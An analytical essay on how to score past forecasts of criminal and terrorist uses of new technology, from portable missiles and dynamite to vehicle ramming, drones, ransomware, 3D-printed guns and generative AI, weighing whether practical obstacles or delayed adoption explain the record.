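# Forecasts of New Criminal and Terrorist Uses of Technology, and Whether Practical Obstacles Overtake Them

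## What these forecasts say and how to score them

A misuse forecast is a prediction that criminals, terrorists or armies will use a new technology for serious harm. Experts have made such forecasts for more than a century. In recent decades, the forecasts have been about stolen nuclear material, engineered germs, anonymous digital money, small drones and automated hacking. Governments act on them, often before any harm has appeared. Whether governments should trust them depends on how accurate past forecasts have been, which is surprisingly hard to judge.

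In RAND's *Can We Predict Where Terrorists Will Strike Next?* (2017), Brian Michael Jenkins, an American analyst who was already writing about terrorism in the 1970s, recalled that years earlier analysts had worried about surface-to-air missiles, which terrorists went on to use only rarely. He said the same analysts failed to anticipate the internet, which was then new and later changed how terrorists communicate, recruit and plan.

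The worry about missiles was reasonable at the time. Jenkins, in *Terrorism Works -- Sometimes*, a paper from the mid-1970s, reported that troops had surrounded London's airport because officials feared an attack on an airliner with portable Soviet-made missiles. Jenkins (1975), in *High Technology Terrorism and Surrogate War*, then wrote that a new range of small, accurate weapons "will undoubtedly find their way into the hands of terrorists". Some did. C. Wes Spain, in a chapter of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Strategic Latency Red White Blue* (2019), cites US government figures from 2011 showing that portable missiles had hit 40 civilian aircraft since 1975, or roughly one a year worldwide, causing about 28 crashes and more than 800 deaths. Whether Jenkins was right in 1975 depends on which of his sentences one scores, and by what rules.

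### Forecasts and scenarios

A scenario describes something that could happen, without giving it a probability or date. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations panel on climate science, defines climate scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, attribute the division between scenario planners and forecasters to a disagreement about what anyone can know. Scenario planners think there are so many possible futures that one can only ask whether each is plausible, while forecasters think one can work out the odds. According to *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, policymakers can't learn from scenario planning which future is more likely, and forecasting provides a probability only for very narrow questions.

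Forecasts and scenarios often appear in the same document. Jenkins's 1975 paper contains both a forecast, the "undoubtedly" sentence about weapons, and a scenario in which armies "could become increasingly irrelevant" as providers of security. A hurried reader can miss the "could". Jenkins later complained in his RAND commentary that people often misread possibilities as forecasts. In the early 1980s, for example, he suggested that terrorists might fly hijacked airliners into large buildings. After September 2001 this looked like a successful forecast, but Jenkins declines credit for it because hijackers had threatened in 1972 to fly a plane into the nuclear facilities at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and he had only repeated the idea as a possibility. By the same standard, he should not be blamed for scenarios that never happened.

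Jenkins reports that many people say "not if, but when" about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. The phrase gives no date, so it can't be proved wrong, even though it sounds bolder than a forecast. A single attack would prove the speaker right, but if none has come after fifty years, the speaker can still say that one is coming. A listener therefore learns very little from the phrase about how worried to be this year.

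A forecast with a deadline can be scored once the deadline passes. *Collecting Expert Predictions about Terrorist Attacks* (Schneier, 2012) quotes John Mueller, a critic of terrorism warnings, on a 2006 survey by *Foreign Policy* magazine. The magazine asked 116 members of the American foreign-policy establishment how likely it was that an attack on the scale of 9/11 would happen again in the United States by the end of 2011. Seventy per cent called it likely, 9 per cent certain and 21 per cent unlikely. No such attack happened by the deadline.

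### What gets in the way

Friction is anything that makes a technically possible use slow, expensive, unreliable or unattractive in practice. Because of friction, a scenario can be technically sound and still not happen.

The most obvious practical obstacle is money. In 1975 Jenkins pointed out that a group wanting prisoners freed, or a few million dollars, had cheaper ways to get them than seizing a nuclear reactor. Engineering is another obstacle, and he noted that a group that managed to steal a nuclear weapon would still find it technically difficult to set off. Hands-on skill matters even where the instructions are public, because much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and from one another. *Dogs That Haven't Barked* (Roseman and Zikry, 2016), an annotated bibliography, summarises a workshop on synthetic biology which found that a lack of tacit knowledge limits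 anyone trying to reproduce an experiment from written information alone. Reliability is a further obstacle, since about 12 of the 40 aircraft that missiles hit did not crash.

Other obstacles come from the people around the offender. Criminals find it hard to trust each other, because a customer who pays a stranger for an illegal service cannot go to court if the stranger keeps the money. Habit also keeps terrorists using familiar weapons. When Jenkins wrote in 2017, bombs still made up three-quarters of terrorist attacks, and the guns differed little from those of fifty years before. New equipment can raise the risk of capture, as it did for the Arab terrorists whom police caught with portable missiles outside Rome's airport in the 1970s. Defenders also respond by reducing the supply of weapons. The U.S. Department of State says its weapons-destruction programme has removed more than 43,000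 vulnerable shoulder-fired and anti-tank missiles around the world since 2006.

Spain thinks analysts habitually study the engineering and neglect the people. His Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory chapter lists questions a group would have to answer before firing a missile at an airliner: whether mass killing would serve its aims, whether some other target would do as well, whether it could recruit and train someone, get the weapon to a suitable place, and withstand police pressure in the meantime, and whether the weapon works. An unfavorable answer to any one of these may be enough to end the plan.

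Small obstacles therefore add up quickly. Suppose a plot has to clear five obstacles and has a 70 per cent chance at each. If the obstacles are independent, it clears all five about 17 per cent of the time (0.7^5). This somewhat understates the plot's chance of success, because a group competent enough to clear one obstacle is more likely to clear the next, so obstacles are seldom independent, and a group that fails can try again. Some obstacles also shrink as a technology matures, since it tends to get cheaper and easier to use, but its maturing does not give offenders a motive to use it.

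### Five verdicts

Many misuse forecasts come true late or in a different form, so a five-verdict outcome scale suits most of them better than a plain right or wrong.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Arrived on time | The harm that the forecast describes happened by the date it gives |
| Arrived late | The same harm happened, but after that date |
| Arrived in another form | The technology did serve serious harm, but with a different user, target or method |
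| Not arrived | The date has passed and nothing matching the forecast has happened |
| Too vague to score | The wording lacks a date, a clear event or a threshold, so careful readers would disagree about the verdict |

A forecast without an explicit date can still receive one of the first four verdicts if the surrounding text implies a time period, for example with the phrase "within a generation".

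Scorers should judge a forecast by its exact wording before asking whether the forecaster had the right general idea, because a loose reading lets almost anything count as a hit. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser discusses a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means access for thousands of people or for millions or billions. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is precise enough for anyone with the measurements to score.

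Jenkins's 1975 paper is hard to score under this rule. His forecast that terrorists would get hold of portable weapons came true on time, but it was easy to get right because, as he noted, they already had some of them. He also wrote that the toll of terrorism, then small compared with the world's other violence, was likely to change over the next ten to twenty years. That forecast gives a period but no amount, so it is too vague to score. People remember the paper for the possibility of missiles being used against civil aviation, which in hindsight looks like part of a failed forecast, but Jenkins raised it only as a scenario that was disconcerting to think about.

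### When the forecaster gives a number

Where a forecast comes with a probability, a finer measure is available. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80 per cent:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster's overall score is their average score across many questions. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25 and provides no information.

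The score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has probability *p* but announces *q* should expect a score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The choice of *q* affects only the first term, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Exaggerating a danger to get attention therefore makes the expected score worse, as does playing it down.

The old misuse forecasts almost never come with numbers. Muehlhauser found the same across long-range forecasting. Forecasters either give no degree of confidence or use words such as "possibly" and "likely", which people interpret very differently. The 2006 survey has this flaw too. The experts who said "certain" score 1, the worst possible. The larger group who said "likely" would score 0.36 if they meant 60 per cent and 0.81 if they meant 90, and a single quiet period cannot prove "likely" wrong. Most of the historical record can therefore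 be judged only by the five verdicts.

### Traps in counting

With a scale in hand it is tempting to collect forecasts, mark them and announce a success rate. Several things make that rate untrustworthy.

People remember forecasts selectively. Muehlhauser noticed that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list a few predictions that look prescient, while writers who doubt it list a few that failed badly. Failed forecasts of crime and terrorism are especially memorable, because a predicted catastrophe that never came makes a good story, while a dull forecast that came true soon seems too obvious to have needed making. The people who issue warnings also skew the record. Spain argues that they would rather warn unnecessarily than miss an attack, because a threat that fails to appear can be explained in many ways, but an attack that nobody warned of counts as a failure of warning. If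 he is right, many past warnings were closer to precautions than to best guesses, and scoring them as best guesses makes the forecasters look worse than they were.

A warning may also prove wrong because it prompts people to prevent what it predicts. *Long-Term Energy Forecasts (2002)*, a review of predictions more than two decades ahead, makes the general point that a good forecast can change people's behaviour, which may then make the forecast's numbers wrong. Perhaps missile attacks on airliners stayed rare because officials took the danger seriously. Spain accepts that government attention made the weapons much harder to get and use, but denies that this fully explains why the harm fell so far short of the warnings. The dates partly support him. The American count of 43,000 missiles removed starts in 2006, some thirty years after Jenkins's paper, so those removals cannot explain why attacks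 were rare before then, although airport patrols and arrests might.

Any forecaster whose prediction failed can claim that the threat was prevented. This claim is more credible when there is more evidence of prevention, such as seized weapons, arrested plotters and attempts that failed because of a particular defence. If nobody seems to have tried, some other practical obstacle is usually the better explanation, although a defence that deterred everyone would also leave no visible attempts.

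Lastly, nobody has a full list of forecasts from which to draw a fair sample. *How accurate are your forecasts (2009)*, an article by working futurists, explains that forecasts often belong to the client who paid for them and cannot be published, and that there is little incentive to revisit old ones. Muehlhauser found no sign that anyone connected with even the most prominent long-range studies had checked how they turned out. The collections that exist tend to have a theme. The Livermore laboratory's 2016 workshop, for which Roseman and Zikry compiled their bibliography, set out to explain why some consistently predicted threats had not had the forecast impact, and took biotechnology and portable missiles as its cases. Cases picked because the harm fell short can show why forecasts fail, but not how often. Even a complete archive of forecasts would leave out the harms that nobody forecast,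 such as those of the internet.

People who know all this still interpret the record in three ways. Some, including Jenkins for the most part, conclude that practical obstacles usually prevent the predicted uses and that offenders stay with simple methods that work. Others argue that the predicted harm does arrive, but later than forecast, once the technology becomes cheap and easy enough. A third group holds that the absence of a rare disaster so far is weak evidence that the risk is low, because a very harmful event that is unlikely in any one year can be a real danger even if it doesn't happen for decades.

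## The view that practical obstacles usually win

People who hold this view accept that terrorists use new technology. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, describe terrorists as early adopters of newspapers in the nineteenth century, television in the twentieth and social media in the twenty-first. Terrorists want an audience, so they quickly take up whatever helps them reach one. For the attack itself, they are much more likely to use what is cheap, easy and at hand.

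Groups probably experiment more with publicity than with weapons largely because a failed weapon has worse consequences. A group can try again the next day if a video won't upload, but if a bomb doesn't go off, its members may go to prison and the police may learn what it was planning.

### What a tool offers its user

Glazzard and colleagues base their argument on affordances, the things a tool lets a particular user do, whatever its designer intended. The psychologist James Gibson developed the idea to describe animals and their surroundings. A tree, for example, may offer an animal food, an escape from predators or a view. Their example from terrorism is the Memopark, a Swiss clockwork timer that reminded motorists when their parking was about to run out. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA, an Irish republican armed group, discovered that this cheap and reliable timer was also useful in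 bombs. Its inventors presumably had no idea that anyone could use it this way.

A false affordance is a use that a tool seems to have but doesn't. The user may have misunderstood the tool, or the tool may not work well enough. If the parking timers had tended to stop at random, they would have looked just as promising to the IRA, but the affordance would have been false.

An affordance depends on the user as well as the tool, which is a reason to doubt many forecasts of misuse. Forecasters usually learn what a technology can do when it is used by the specialists who developed it. A few untrained people working in a rented flat and afraid of arrest may get far worse results. Glazzard and colleagues find many scenarios in which AI helps terrorists invent a new kind of attack, but much less evidence of a workable way to get from a chatbot's answer to a new method.

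### Two checklists

Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman, criminologists who study how to make crimes harder to commit, wrote *Policing Terrorism* (2008), a guide for police chiefs from the US Justice Department's COPS Office. It lists nine traits that attract terrorists to a weapon, which form the acronym MURDEROUS: multipurpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe. A weapon is "removable" if one or two people can carry it, "enjoyable" if terrorists get a thrill from using it, and "safe" if it is unlikely to kill them by accident.

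In *Power to the People*, the American security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin lists ten overlapping traits of the technology terrorists tend to adopt. In a review for the American Physical Society, Ruth Howes also quotes Cronin as saying that this technology is "not cutting edge".

Glazzard and colleagues sort the nineteen traits into three groups. Capability covers what the technology can do and what terrorists believe it can do. Availability covers how easily they can get it and use it. Effect covers what it achieves physically and in the minds of the public.

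| Group | Clarke and Newman's traits | Cronin's traits |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Multipurpose, removable, reliable | Multi-use, transportable, concealable, mature, customizable |
| Availability | Undetectable, obtainable, uncomplicated, safe | Accessible, cheap, simple to use, commercially available |
| Effect | Destructive, enjoyable | Effective |

The portable anti-aircraft missile, which worried analysts in the 1970s, illustrates the three groups. Its capability is mixed, since a person can carry it but it does only one job. Its availability is also mixed. According to the COPS Office guide, manufacturers had made an estimated 700,000 of these missiles since the 1970s, and some estimates put the black-market price of an older one at only a few hundred dollars. But the missiles are hard to use, and Clarke and Newman expect terrorists to avoid weapons that demand expertise, partly because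 inexperienced users waste them. They cite attackers who fired a grenade launcher at an Israeli airliner and hit a Yugoslav plane instead. The missile's potential effect is enormous, since a single hit can kill everyone on board an airliner. Terrorists have nonetheless rarely fired one at an airliner.

This fits the checklists, but they could perhaps have explained the opposite outcome too. An analyst who had only the checklists in 1975 could have predicted a wave of attacks from the weapon's price, portability and destructive power. Bombs do badly on safety, and Clarke and Newman note that premature explosions killed many IRA members, yet the bomb is the terrorist's favourite weapon. Neither list gives its traits weights, so an analyst who already knows the outcome can pick whichever trait explains it. Glazzard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested either framework empirically,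 and Clarke and Newman say they arrived at theirs by "trying to think like terrorists". A fair test would rate many weapons before looking up how often terrorists had used them.

Glazzard and colleagues apply the three groups to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content on request. On capability, they accept that it makes propaganda and research on targets faster and cheaper, but regard this as a gain in efficiency more than a new ability. It is widely available, although only 13 per cent of people in Chad, which faces a severe terrorist threat, were online in 2025. They doubt its effect most, because people resist persuasion, everyone else can flood the internet with the same kind of material, and jihadist supporters who revere canonical religious texts may not respect a machine's version. Much of the research behind these doubts about effect concerns older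 media, so it may not apply to a chatbot that argues with one person at length.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise predicts that the change will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Nevertheless, terrorists' use of AI is growing, according to the July 2026 issue of the journal that published Glazzard and colleagues, summarised in WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026).

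### An arsenal that barely changed

The historical evidence is stronger than the checklists. In *The Future Course of International Terrorism*, Jenkins (1985) told a conference in Tel Aviv that he expected little tactical innovation and that tactics, targets and weapons would be "a continuation of the past". Six tactics made up 95 per cent of terrorist incidents: bombings, assassinations, armed assaults, kidnappings, hijackings, and sieges with hostages. His forecast was not an obvious one, since the pollster George Gallup Jr. had just described a nuclear disaster involving terrorists as the danger that seemed most imminent.

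Jenkins also explained that terrorists innovate so little because they can attack almost anything. When one target is guarded, they move to another, which is much easier than inventing a weapon to defeat the guards. Embassy seizures were popular in the 1970s but declined once embassies had better security and governments became more willing to storm the buildings. He thought the terrorists who did innovate did so in small steps, to get around a particular security measure.

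Hoffman (1994), in *Responding to Terrorism Across the Technological Spectrum*, found much the same nine years later. Terrorists still relied on the gun and the bomb, as they had for more than a century, and Hoffman concluded that groups "radical in their politics" were "equally conservative in their operations". Of more than 8,000 international incidents in RAND's records since 1968, only 52 showed any sign that terrorists had plotted mass killing with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or had tried to get or use such weapons. Bombings made up 46 per cent of attacks, assaults on installations 22 per cent, hijackings 12 per cent, assassinations 6 per cent and kidnappings 1 per cent, and these shares had barely changed in 25 years.

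He took the percentages to mean that terrorists use a tactic less often the more complicated it is. That holds for bombing and kidnapping, but hijackings were twice as common as assassinations, and it is hard to believe that taking over an airliner is simpler than shooting someone. Publicity presumably made the extra trouble worthwhile. Terrorists will accept some difficulty for a big enough reward, so ease alone doesn't explain how often they use a tactic.

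More direct evidence comes from Mueller and Stewart, in *The Terrorism Delusion* (2012), who list fifty cases of Islamist extremist terrorism aimed, or apparently aimed, at the United States that came to light after September 2001. Only seven got as far as an attempted attack without the authorities having largely created the plot:

- three gunmen killed 16 people between them, 13 of them at the Fort Hood army base in Texas
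- one man drove a rented car into people on a university campus and injured nine
- three bombers, two on airliners and one in Times Square, killed nobody, because their bombs failed or passengers stopped them

Seven cases are a very small sample, and the pattern ended in 2013, when two brothers killed three people with home-made bombs at the Boston Marathon. Still, most of these attackers could not manage even an ordinary bomb. Many of the other plotters never came close to having a weapon. One scouted the Brooklyn Bridge for al-Qaeda, hoping to bring it down, and decided it would be too difficult.

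In his 2017 RAND commentary, Jenkins wrote that terrorism seemed to have escalated "horizontally rather than vertically", with small attacks spreading instead of the largest attacks growing deadlier. He noted that the death toll of the worst attacks had grown tenfold every 10 to 15 years between 1970 and 2001. After the attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, many analysts had extrapolated the trend and begun to think about attacks that would kill tens or hundreds of thousands. Only biological or nuclear weapons could kill on that scale, so these analysts came to presume that terrorists would use them.

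### Why experts predict the worst

If simple weapons are so dominant, experts' continued warnings about exotic ones need explaining. John Mueller, the critic who drew attention to the failed 2006 survey of the foreign-policy establishment, thinks incentives explain them. In The National Interest's *New Year Brings Good News on Terrorism* (2012), he endorses the argument that predicting disaster is always safe, because an expert who turns out to be right looks like a seer and nobody remembers one who turns out to be wrong. He quotes Michael Sheehan, formerly New York City's deputy director for counterterrorism, who said that no expert or leader wants to look soft on terrorism and that "it's always safer to predict the worst".

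Mueller and Stewart recount that in 2003 Sheehan concluded that al-Qaeda "was simply not very good" and told his superiors in the police department. They worried mainly that support for counterterrorism would crumble if the public heard this, and everyone agreed that he should keep the estimate to himself for a while. A count of public warnings that year would therefore have missed at least one well-informed dissenter.

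Forecasters can also easily move a failed prediction to a later date. Late in 2003, almost three-quarters of a group of more than 200 business and government executives, many of them security specialists, thought a major terrorist strike on the United States was likely before the end of 2004. After the November election passed without one, Hoffman and others told a reporter that the months after the election might be more dangerous than the months before. Other warnings set no date. *Terror predictions* (Mueller, 2012), a collection of quotations going back to 1974, includes an official's statement from 2005 that "any attack of any kind could occur at any time", which is too vague to score on the five-verdict scale.

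The incentive argument explains why alarming forecasts are common, but an expert with a bad motive can still be right. Mueller's collection is also a poor sample, because he is a sceptic who gathered it to make a point. If incentives always pushed experts towards alarm, they should also have exaggerated the threat from al-Qaeda before the 2001 attacks. Sheehan thought they had underestimated it then and overestimated it afterwards, which looks more like a reaction to the latest event than a permanent bias.

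Bakker's wider review, *Forecasting Terrorism* (2012), supports that interpretation. It examined more than sixty publications from 2000 to 2012 on the future of terrorism. Their forecasts were poor, especially of major changes in how terrorists operate, and most of the publications revealed more about terrorism at the time of writing than about its future. This is a problem both for the alarmists, who tended to extrapolate from the latest atrocity, and for anyone who forecasts that terrorists will carry on as before, since that forecast fails when a major change comes.

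Alarm about a threat can also grow without anyone having new evidence, or even a selfish motive. Glazzard and colleagues call this an "availability cascade", a term they borrow from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People judge a danger partly by how easily it comes to mind. When experts and politicians discuss a threat, it seems more plausible, so more people discuss it, and it seems more plausible still.

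Money and attention that governments give to an imagined attack are not available for more likely ones, and Glazzard and colleagues consider AI-assisted hacking by hostile states and organised criminals potentially a far greater danger than AI-assisted terrorism. Their most serious example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The fear that weapons of mass destruction would reach groups such as al-Qaeda was an important part of the public case for the war, though not the only reason for it, and they believe that a more sober view of what terrorists could do might have led to greater caution. Mueller and Stewart attribute the loss of trillions of dollars and tens of thousands of lives in distant wars to overreaction. However, much of that spending followed a real attack, so forecasts of exotic weapons can be only partly responsible.

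### What forecasters overlooked

While leaders warned about weapons of mass destruction and, later, cyberattacks, terrorists were learning how much harm they could do with knives and vehicles. In July 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, France, killing 86 people and injuring more than 430. The Counter Extremism Project's *Vehicles as Weapons of Terror* (2026) describes it as the deadliest modern vehicle attack in Europe and the start of a worldwide wave of such attacks.

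A car or lorry has nearly every trait on the two checklists. It is cheap to rent, legal to drive, reliable and inconspicuous, and millions of people already know how to use one. The danger was also easy to foresee. The attack on the American campus was in 2006, and Jenkins and Butterworth's *Smashing into Crowds* reports that jihadists had urged their followers to use vehicles since 2010.

Attackers have continued to use vehicle ramming. Jenkins and Butterworth (2025), in *Is It Time to Think Seriously About Vehicle Ramming Attacks?*, counted 15 ramming attacks worldwide in six months, with 71 deaths. About half the deaths came from one attack in China, and another 14 from one in New Orleans. Mineta Transportation Institute's *Update on Vehicle Rammings* finds that attacks and deaths are gradually increasing in the United States. Some of the drivers are not terrorists but mentally disturbed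 people with no political cause.

In March 2019 a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast live on Facebook as he began an attack on two mosques that killed 51 people. The guns were conventional, but letting strangers watch from the attacker's point of view was new. In 2016, Maura Conway and Joseph Dillon had published a study of livestreamed terrorist attacks as a future trend. Glazzard and colleagues think such work has held up much better than the warnings of catastrophic cyberweapons.

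Online recruitment may have mattered most, because it changed who carries out attacks. Jenkins argued in 2017 that social media let terrorist groups enlist distant people with limited abilities whom they had never trained. Such recruits could drive into a crowd but not build a sophisticated weapon. If he is right, a new communication technology made the typical attack cruder, whereas some forecasters had expected technology to make terrorists more sophisticated.

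In 1994 Hoffman had similarly warned that loose groups of part-time amateurs were replacing disciplined organisations, and that they might be more dangerous because nobody was restraining them. He expected this trend, the rise of religious terrorism and the growing skill of some veteran groups to weaken terrorists' reluctance to kill on a large scale, and perhaps to end their long reliance on guns and bombs. Such amateurs did appear, but they mostly used simple weapons.

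### When a difficult method becomes easy

A weakness of this view is that the criteria in its checklists ("cheap", "simple to use", "mature" and "commercially available") describe a technology at one moment, and each can change. Dynamite was a recent invention when nineteenth-century terrorists took it up, and Glazzard and colleagues count it among the origins of modern terrorism. The weapon used by the conservative terrorist in Hoffman's account had also once been new.

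Small drones have gone through the same change more recently. Dass (2026) reports in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* that states and armed groups have adopted them in almost every modern conflict zone, from Africa to the Middle East and parts of Asia. Cronin, whose list the sceptics use, worries because today's digital tools are so accessible, and in FFI's *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* likens them more to dynamite than to nuclear weapons.

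Early failures can mislead observers into concluding that practical obstacles have stopped a terrorist group from using a technology. Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear (2020), in *Terrorists and Technological Innovation*, argue that botched attacks are part of how terrorist groups learn. VOX-Pol's *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* describes a typical sequence in which a group first does badly with a consumer technology, benefits as manufacturers improve the product for ordinary customers, and then suddenly succeeds. Companies and governments respond only after that success.

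This makes the sceptics' claim hard to test, because they can say that any technology terrorists ignore was too difficult and any they adopt had become simple. To make a forecast, sceptics would have to say in advance how cheap, reliable and easy a technology must be before they expect terrorists to use it. Neither checklist gives such a threshold.

The attacks of September 2001 are the hardest case for this view. Jenkins wrote that if police had arrested the hijackers a week earlier, people might have dismissed their plan as far-fetched, "which it was". Mueller and Stewart attribute its success largely to luck. The 19 hijackers used knives and one of the six familiar tactics, as a sceptic can point out, but knowing that the weapons would be simple did not help anyone judge how many people attackers could kill with them. In his 1985 paper Jenkins was right that weapons would change little,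 but he also reasoned that terrorists without exotic weapons were approaching the limits of their violence. He expected attacks with hundreds of deaths to remain the outer limit for the foreseeable future, and sixteen years later the September attacks killed nearly 3,000 people.

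## The view that the forecasts are early, not wrong

Practical obstacles can delay a misuse for years without preventing it. People who take this view think many forecasters were right about the danger and wrong only about the date. They worry that governments will treat years without incidents as proof that a forecast was foolish, and will be unprepared when the technology becomes cheap and easy to use.

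Audrey Kurth Cronin, whose list of traits the sceptics use, makes a detailed historical case for this view in *Power to the People* (2020). She argues that today's spread of dangerous technology to ordinary people is a very old trend getting worse. Governments or scientific elites keep "closed" technologies, such as nuclear weapons, to themselves, but anyone can buy, use and adapt an "open" technology, and somebody eventually adapts it for violence.

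### From factories to bombers

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and industry wanted it for railways and mines. Fourteen years later, the Russian revolutionaries of Narodnaya Volya ("People's Will") used it to kill Tsar Alexander II. Cronin (2020) writes in *Technology and Strategic Surprise* that dynamite started the first worldwide wave of modern terrorism, which killed or injured thousands of civilians.

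Dynamite spread because it was useful and profitable. Rival manufacturers copied it until there were as many as 125 varieties, and people in Oregon could buy it for 36 cents a pound. Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, a review of Cronin's book, writes that the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings happened within 150 miles of an explosives factory. Bombers apparently used explosives sold nearby, so attacks spread as the factories did.

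The assault rifle began as a closed technology. The Soviet army adopted the AK-47 in 1948, but Stalin kept it so secret that even the North Koreans, whom the Soviet Union was arming, did not get it during the Korean War. It first appeared abroad during the Hungarian uprising of 1956, according to *ISSF Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a debate between Cronin and several reviewers. Newspapers around the world then printed a photograph of an insurgent holding one. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, used the rifle to win allies, and within a few years China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were making it. Yugoslavia copied it without permission.

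Rebels beat government forces in about 35 per cent of wars between 1900 and 1949, and in 55 per cent after 1950. Cronin thinks the AK-47 contributed to this rise but was not the only cause. The rifle was simple from the start, so its eight years of secrecy had little to do with price or skill. The secrecy ended because Soviet leaders changed their policy, and an analyst who watched only the engineering would have missed that change.

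Both of these weapons succeeded, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers, asked why the book concentrates on these two, and Cronin answered that it studies "two standout technologies" and was never meant as a random sample. Cronin also discusses explosives that never caught on as dynamite did, among them guncotton and gelignite. An observer could have called each of these a terrorist weapon of the future when it was new. These histories also reveal little about forecasters, because hardly anyone in authority seems to have made the forecast. Hammes notes that the bombings consistently surprised governments, whose own experts had not invented such weapons and did not expect them.

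### Why nothing happens for years

The computer security researcher Ross Anderson and three co-authors, including Clayton, proposed a mechanism for the delay in *Silicon den* (2021), which treats online criminals as entrepreneurs with a new product. Hughes, Collier and Thomas summarise the model in six stages in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026). Although the model was designed for cybercrime, it also fits dynamite quite well.

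| Stage | What it means | Dynamite |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What must exist before anyone can start | Factories produced a stable high explosive |
| Barriers to entry | The skill or resources a beginner needs | The public could buy it cheaply |
| Routes to scale | Ways to grow beyond the first experiments | Anarchist newspapers spread the idea, and successes attracted imitators |
| Bottlenecks | Whatever slows that growth | Bombers depended on nearby supplies |
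| Weak defence | Defenders are absent or ineffective | Governments hesitated to restrict a product that industry wanted |
| Saturation | Hard limits on growth | Few people wanted to bomb anyone |

Criminals move through these stages slowly, partly because they have no investors. On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Anderson's group compares them to people running a technology start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Criminals have to pay for new ideas out of the profits from old ones.

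A single stage can delay all the others. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The first ransomware arrived on floppy disks in 1989, and victims had to post $189 to get their files back, according to The Mob Museum's *The world’s top 5 cybercrime schemes*. Collecting money by post is slow and gives the police an address to watch. Ransomware became a large business only after criminals could take payment in cryptocurrency, more than two decades later.

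The change can be so abrupt because one obstacle may stop far more people than the others. Suppose 10,000 people want to use a technology for some crime, and each has to clear five independent obstacles. Four of the obstacles stop 30 per cent of people each, and the fifth stops 99 per cent. About 24 people succeed (10,000 × 0.7⁴ × 0.01). Removing the four easier obstacles raises the number only to 100, which the police may not notice, while removing just the fifth raises it to about 2,400.

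Imitation magnifies the jump. If each successful user inspires or equips an average of 0.8 new ones, ten pioneers lead to about 50 users in total and the practice dies out. If a better tool raises the average to 1.2, each round of imitation is a fifth larger than the last, and the twentieth brings in nearly 400 new users. Growth continues until offenders start to run out of victims, customers or equipment.

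The best argument for calling a failed forecast early is that one would expect a long period with almost no misuse just before a rapid rise. But one would expect the same if the rise were never going to come. Hughes and colleagues, who find little disruption of cybercrime by AI so far, stress that many criminal experiments fail before they grow and that truly disruptive innovations are extremely rare. So anyone who says that a use is only held back by a bottleneck needs to name the bottleneck and give a reason to think it will be removed.

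Small drones are the main case in which the practical obstacle did disappear. Printed guns are harder to classify because they have passed some stages but not others.

### Guns from a printer

In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published files for a 3D-printable plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, before the group withdrew them at the US State Department's demand. The same month, the Department of Homeland Security warned in a bulletin that people who could not legally buy a gun might print one, and that limiting access might be impossible. Some members of Congress feared that attackers would carry plastic guns past metal detectors.

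The preconditions were therefore in place in 2013, since printers were on sale and the files were free. The barrier was the gun itself, which fired a single shot and could injure whoever was holding it. Police in New South Wales, Australia, made two copies to test, and one burst when they fired it. American criminals also had little reason to print a gun when they could easily get a better, factory-made one. Half of the 1.7 million crime guns that US authorities traced between 2019 and 2023 had turned up at a crime scene within three years of their first retail sale, according to Everytown (2025), a gun-control group.

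Hobbyists nevertheless kept improving the designs and sharing them for free, so printed guns could spread without criminals having to pay for research. Later models combined printed and metal parts and were more reliable. After the army seized power in Myanmar in February 2021, resistance fighters who had few weapons began making such guns. They reportedly used them mainly as a stopgap until they could capture or buy military rifles, which they preferred.

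Individual attackers have used printed guns too. In 2019 a man who tried to storm a synagogue in Halle, Germany, carried home-made guns, some with printed parts. He killed two people nearby, but the guns jammed repeatedly. In December 2024 a gunman in New York killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, with a home-made gun that had a printed frame and silencer. Everytown points out that this was not the first violent crime with a printed gun, although it was the first many people had heard of.

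The police figures fit the pattern that the early-not-wrong view predicts. Police in 20 American cities recovered 32 printed guns at crime scenes in 2020 and 325 in 2024, an average increase of about 79 per cent a year, according to Everytown data reproduced in Briefly's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes*. An Everytown official quoted in The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025) said that recoveries in certain major cities were "doubling or tripling year over year", and compared this with the early growth of "ghost guns", which people assemble at home from kits. Some of the increase may come from police getting better at recognising printed guns.

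They remain a tiny part of American gun crime. Everytown's full data set covers 349,322 crime guns from 52 cities over five years, or about 70,000 a year, and 325 is roughly 0.5% of that. The share within the 20 cities is presumably higher, since they are only part of the sample. A cheaper innovation, the "Glock switch", has been more popular. This small device turns an ordinary pistol into an automatic weapon, and 28 cities recovered more than 1,100 of them in 2024.

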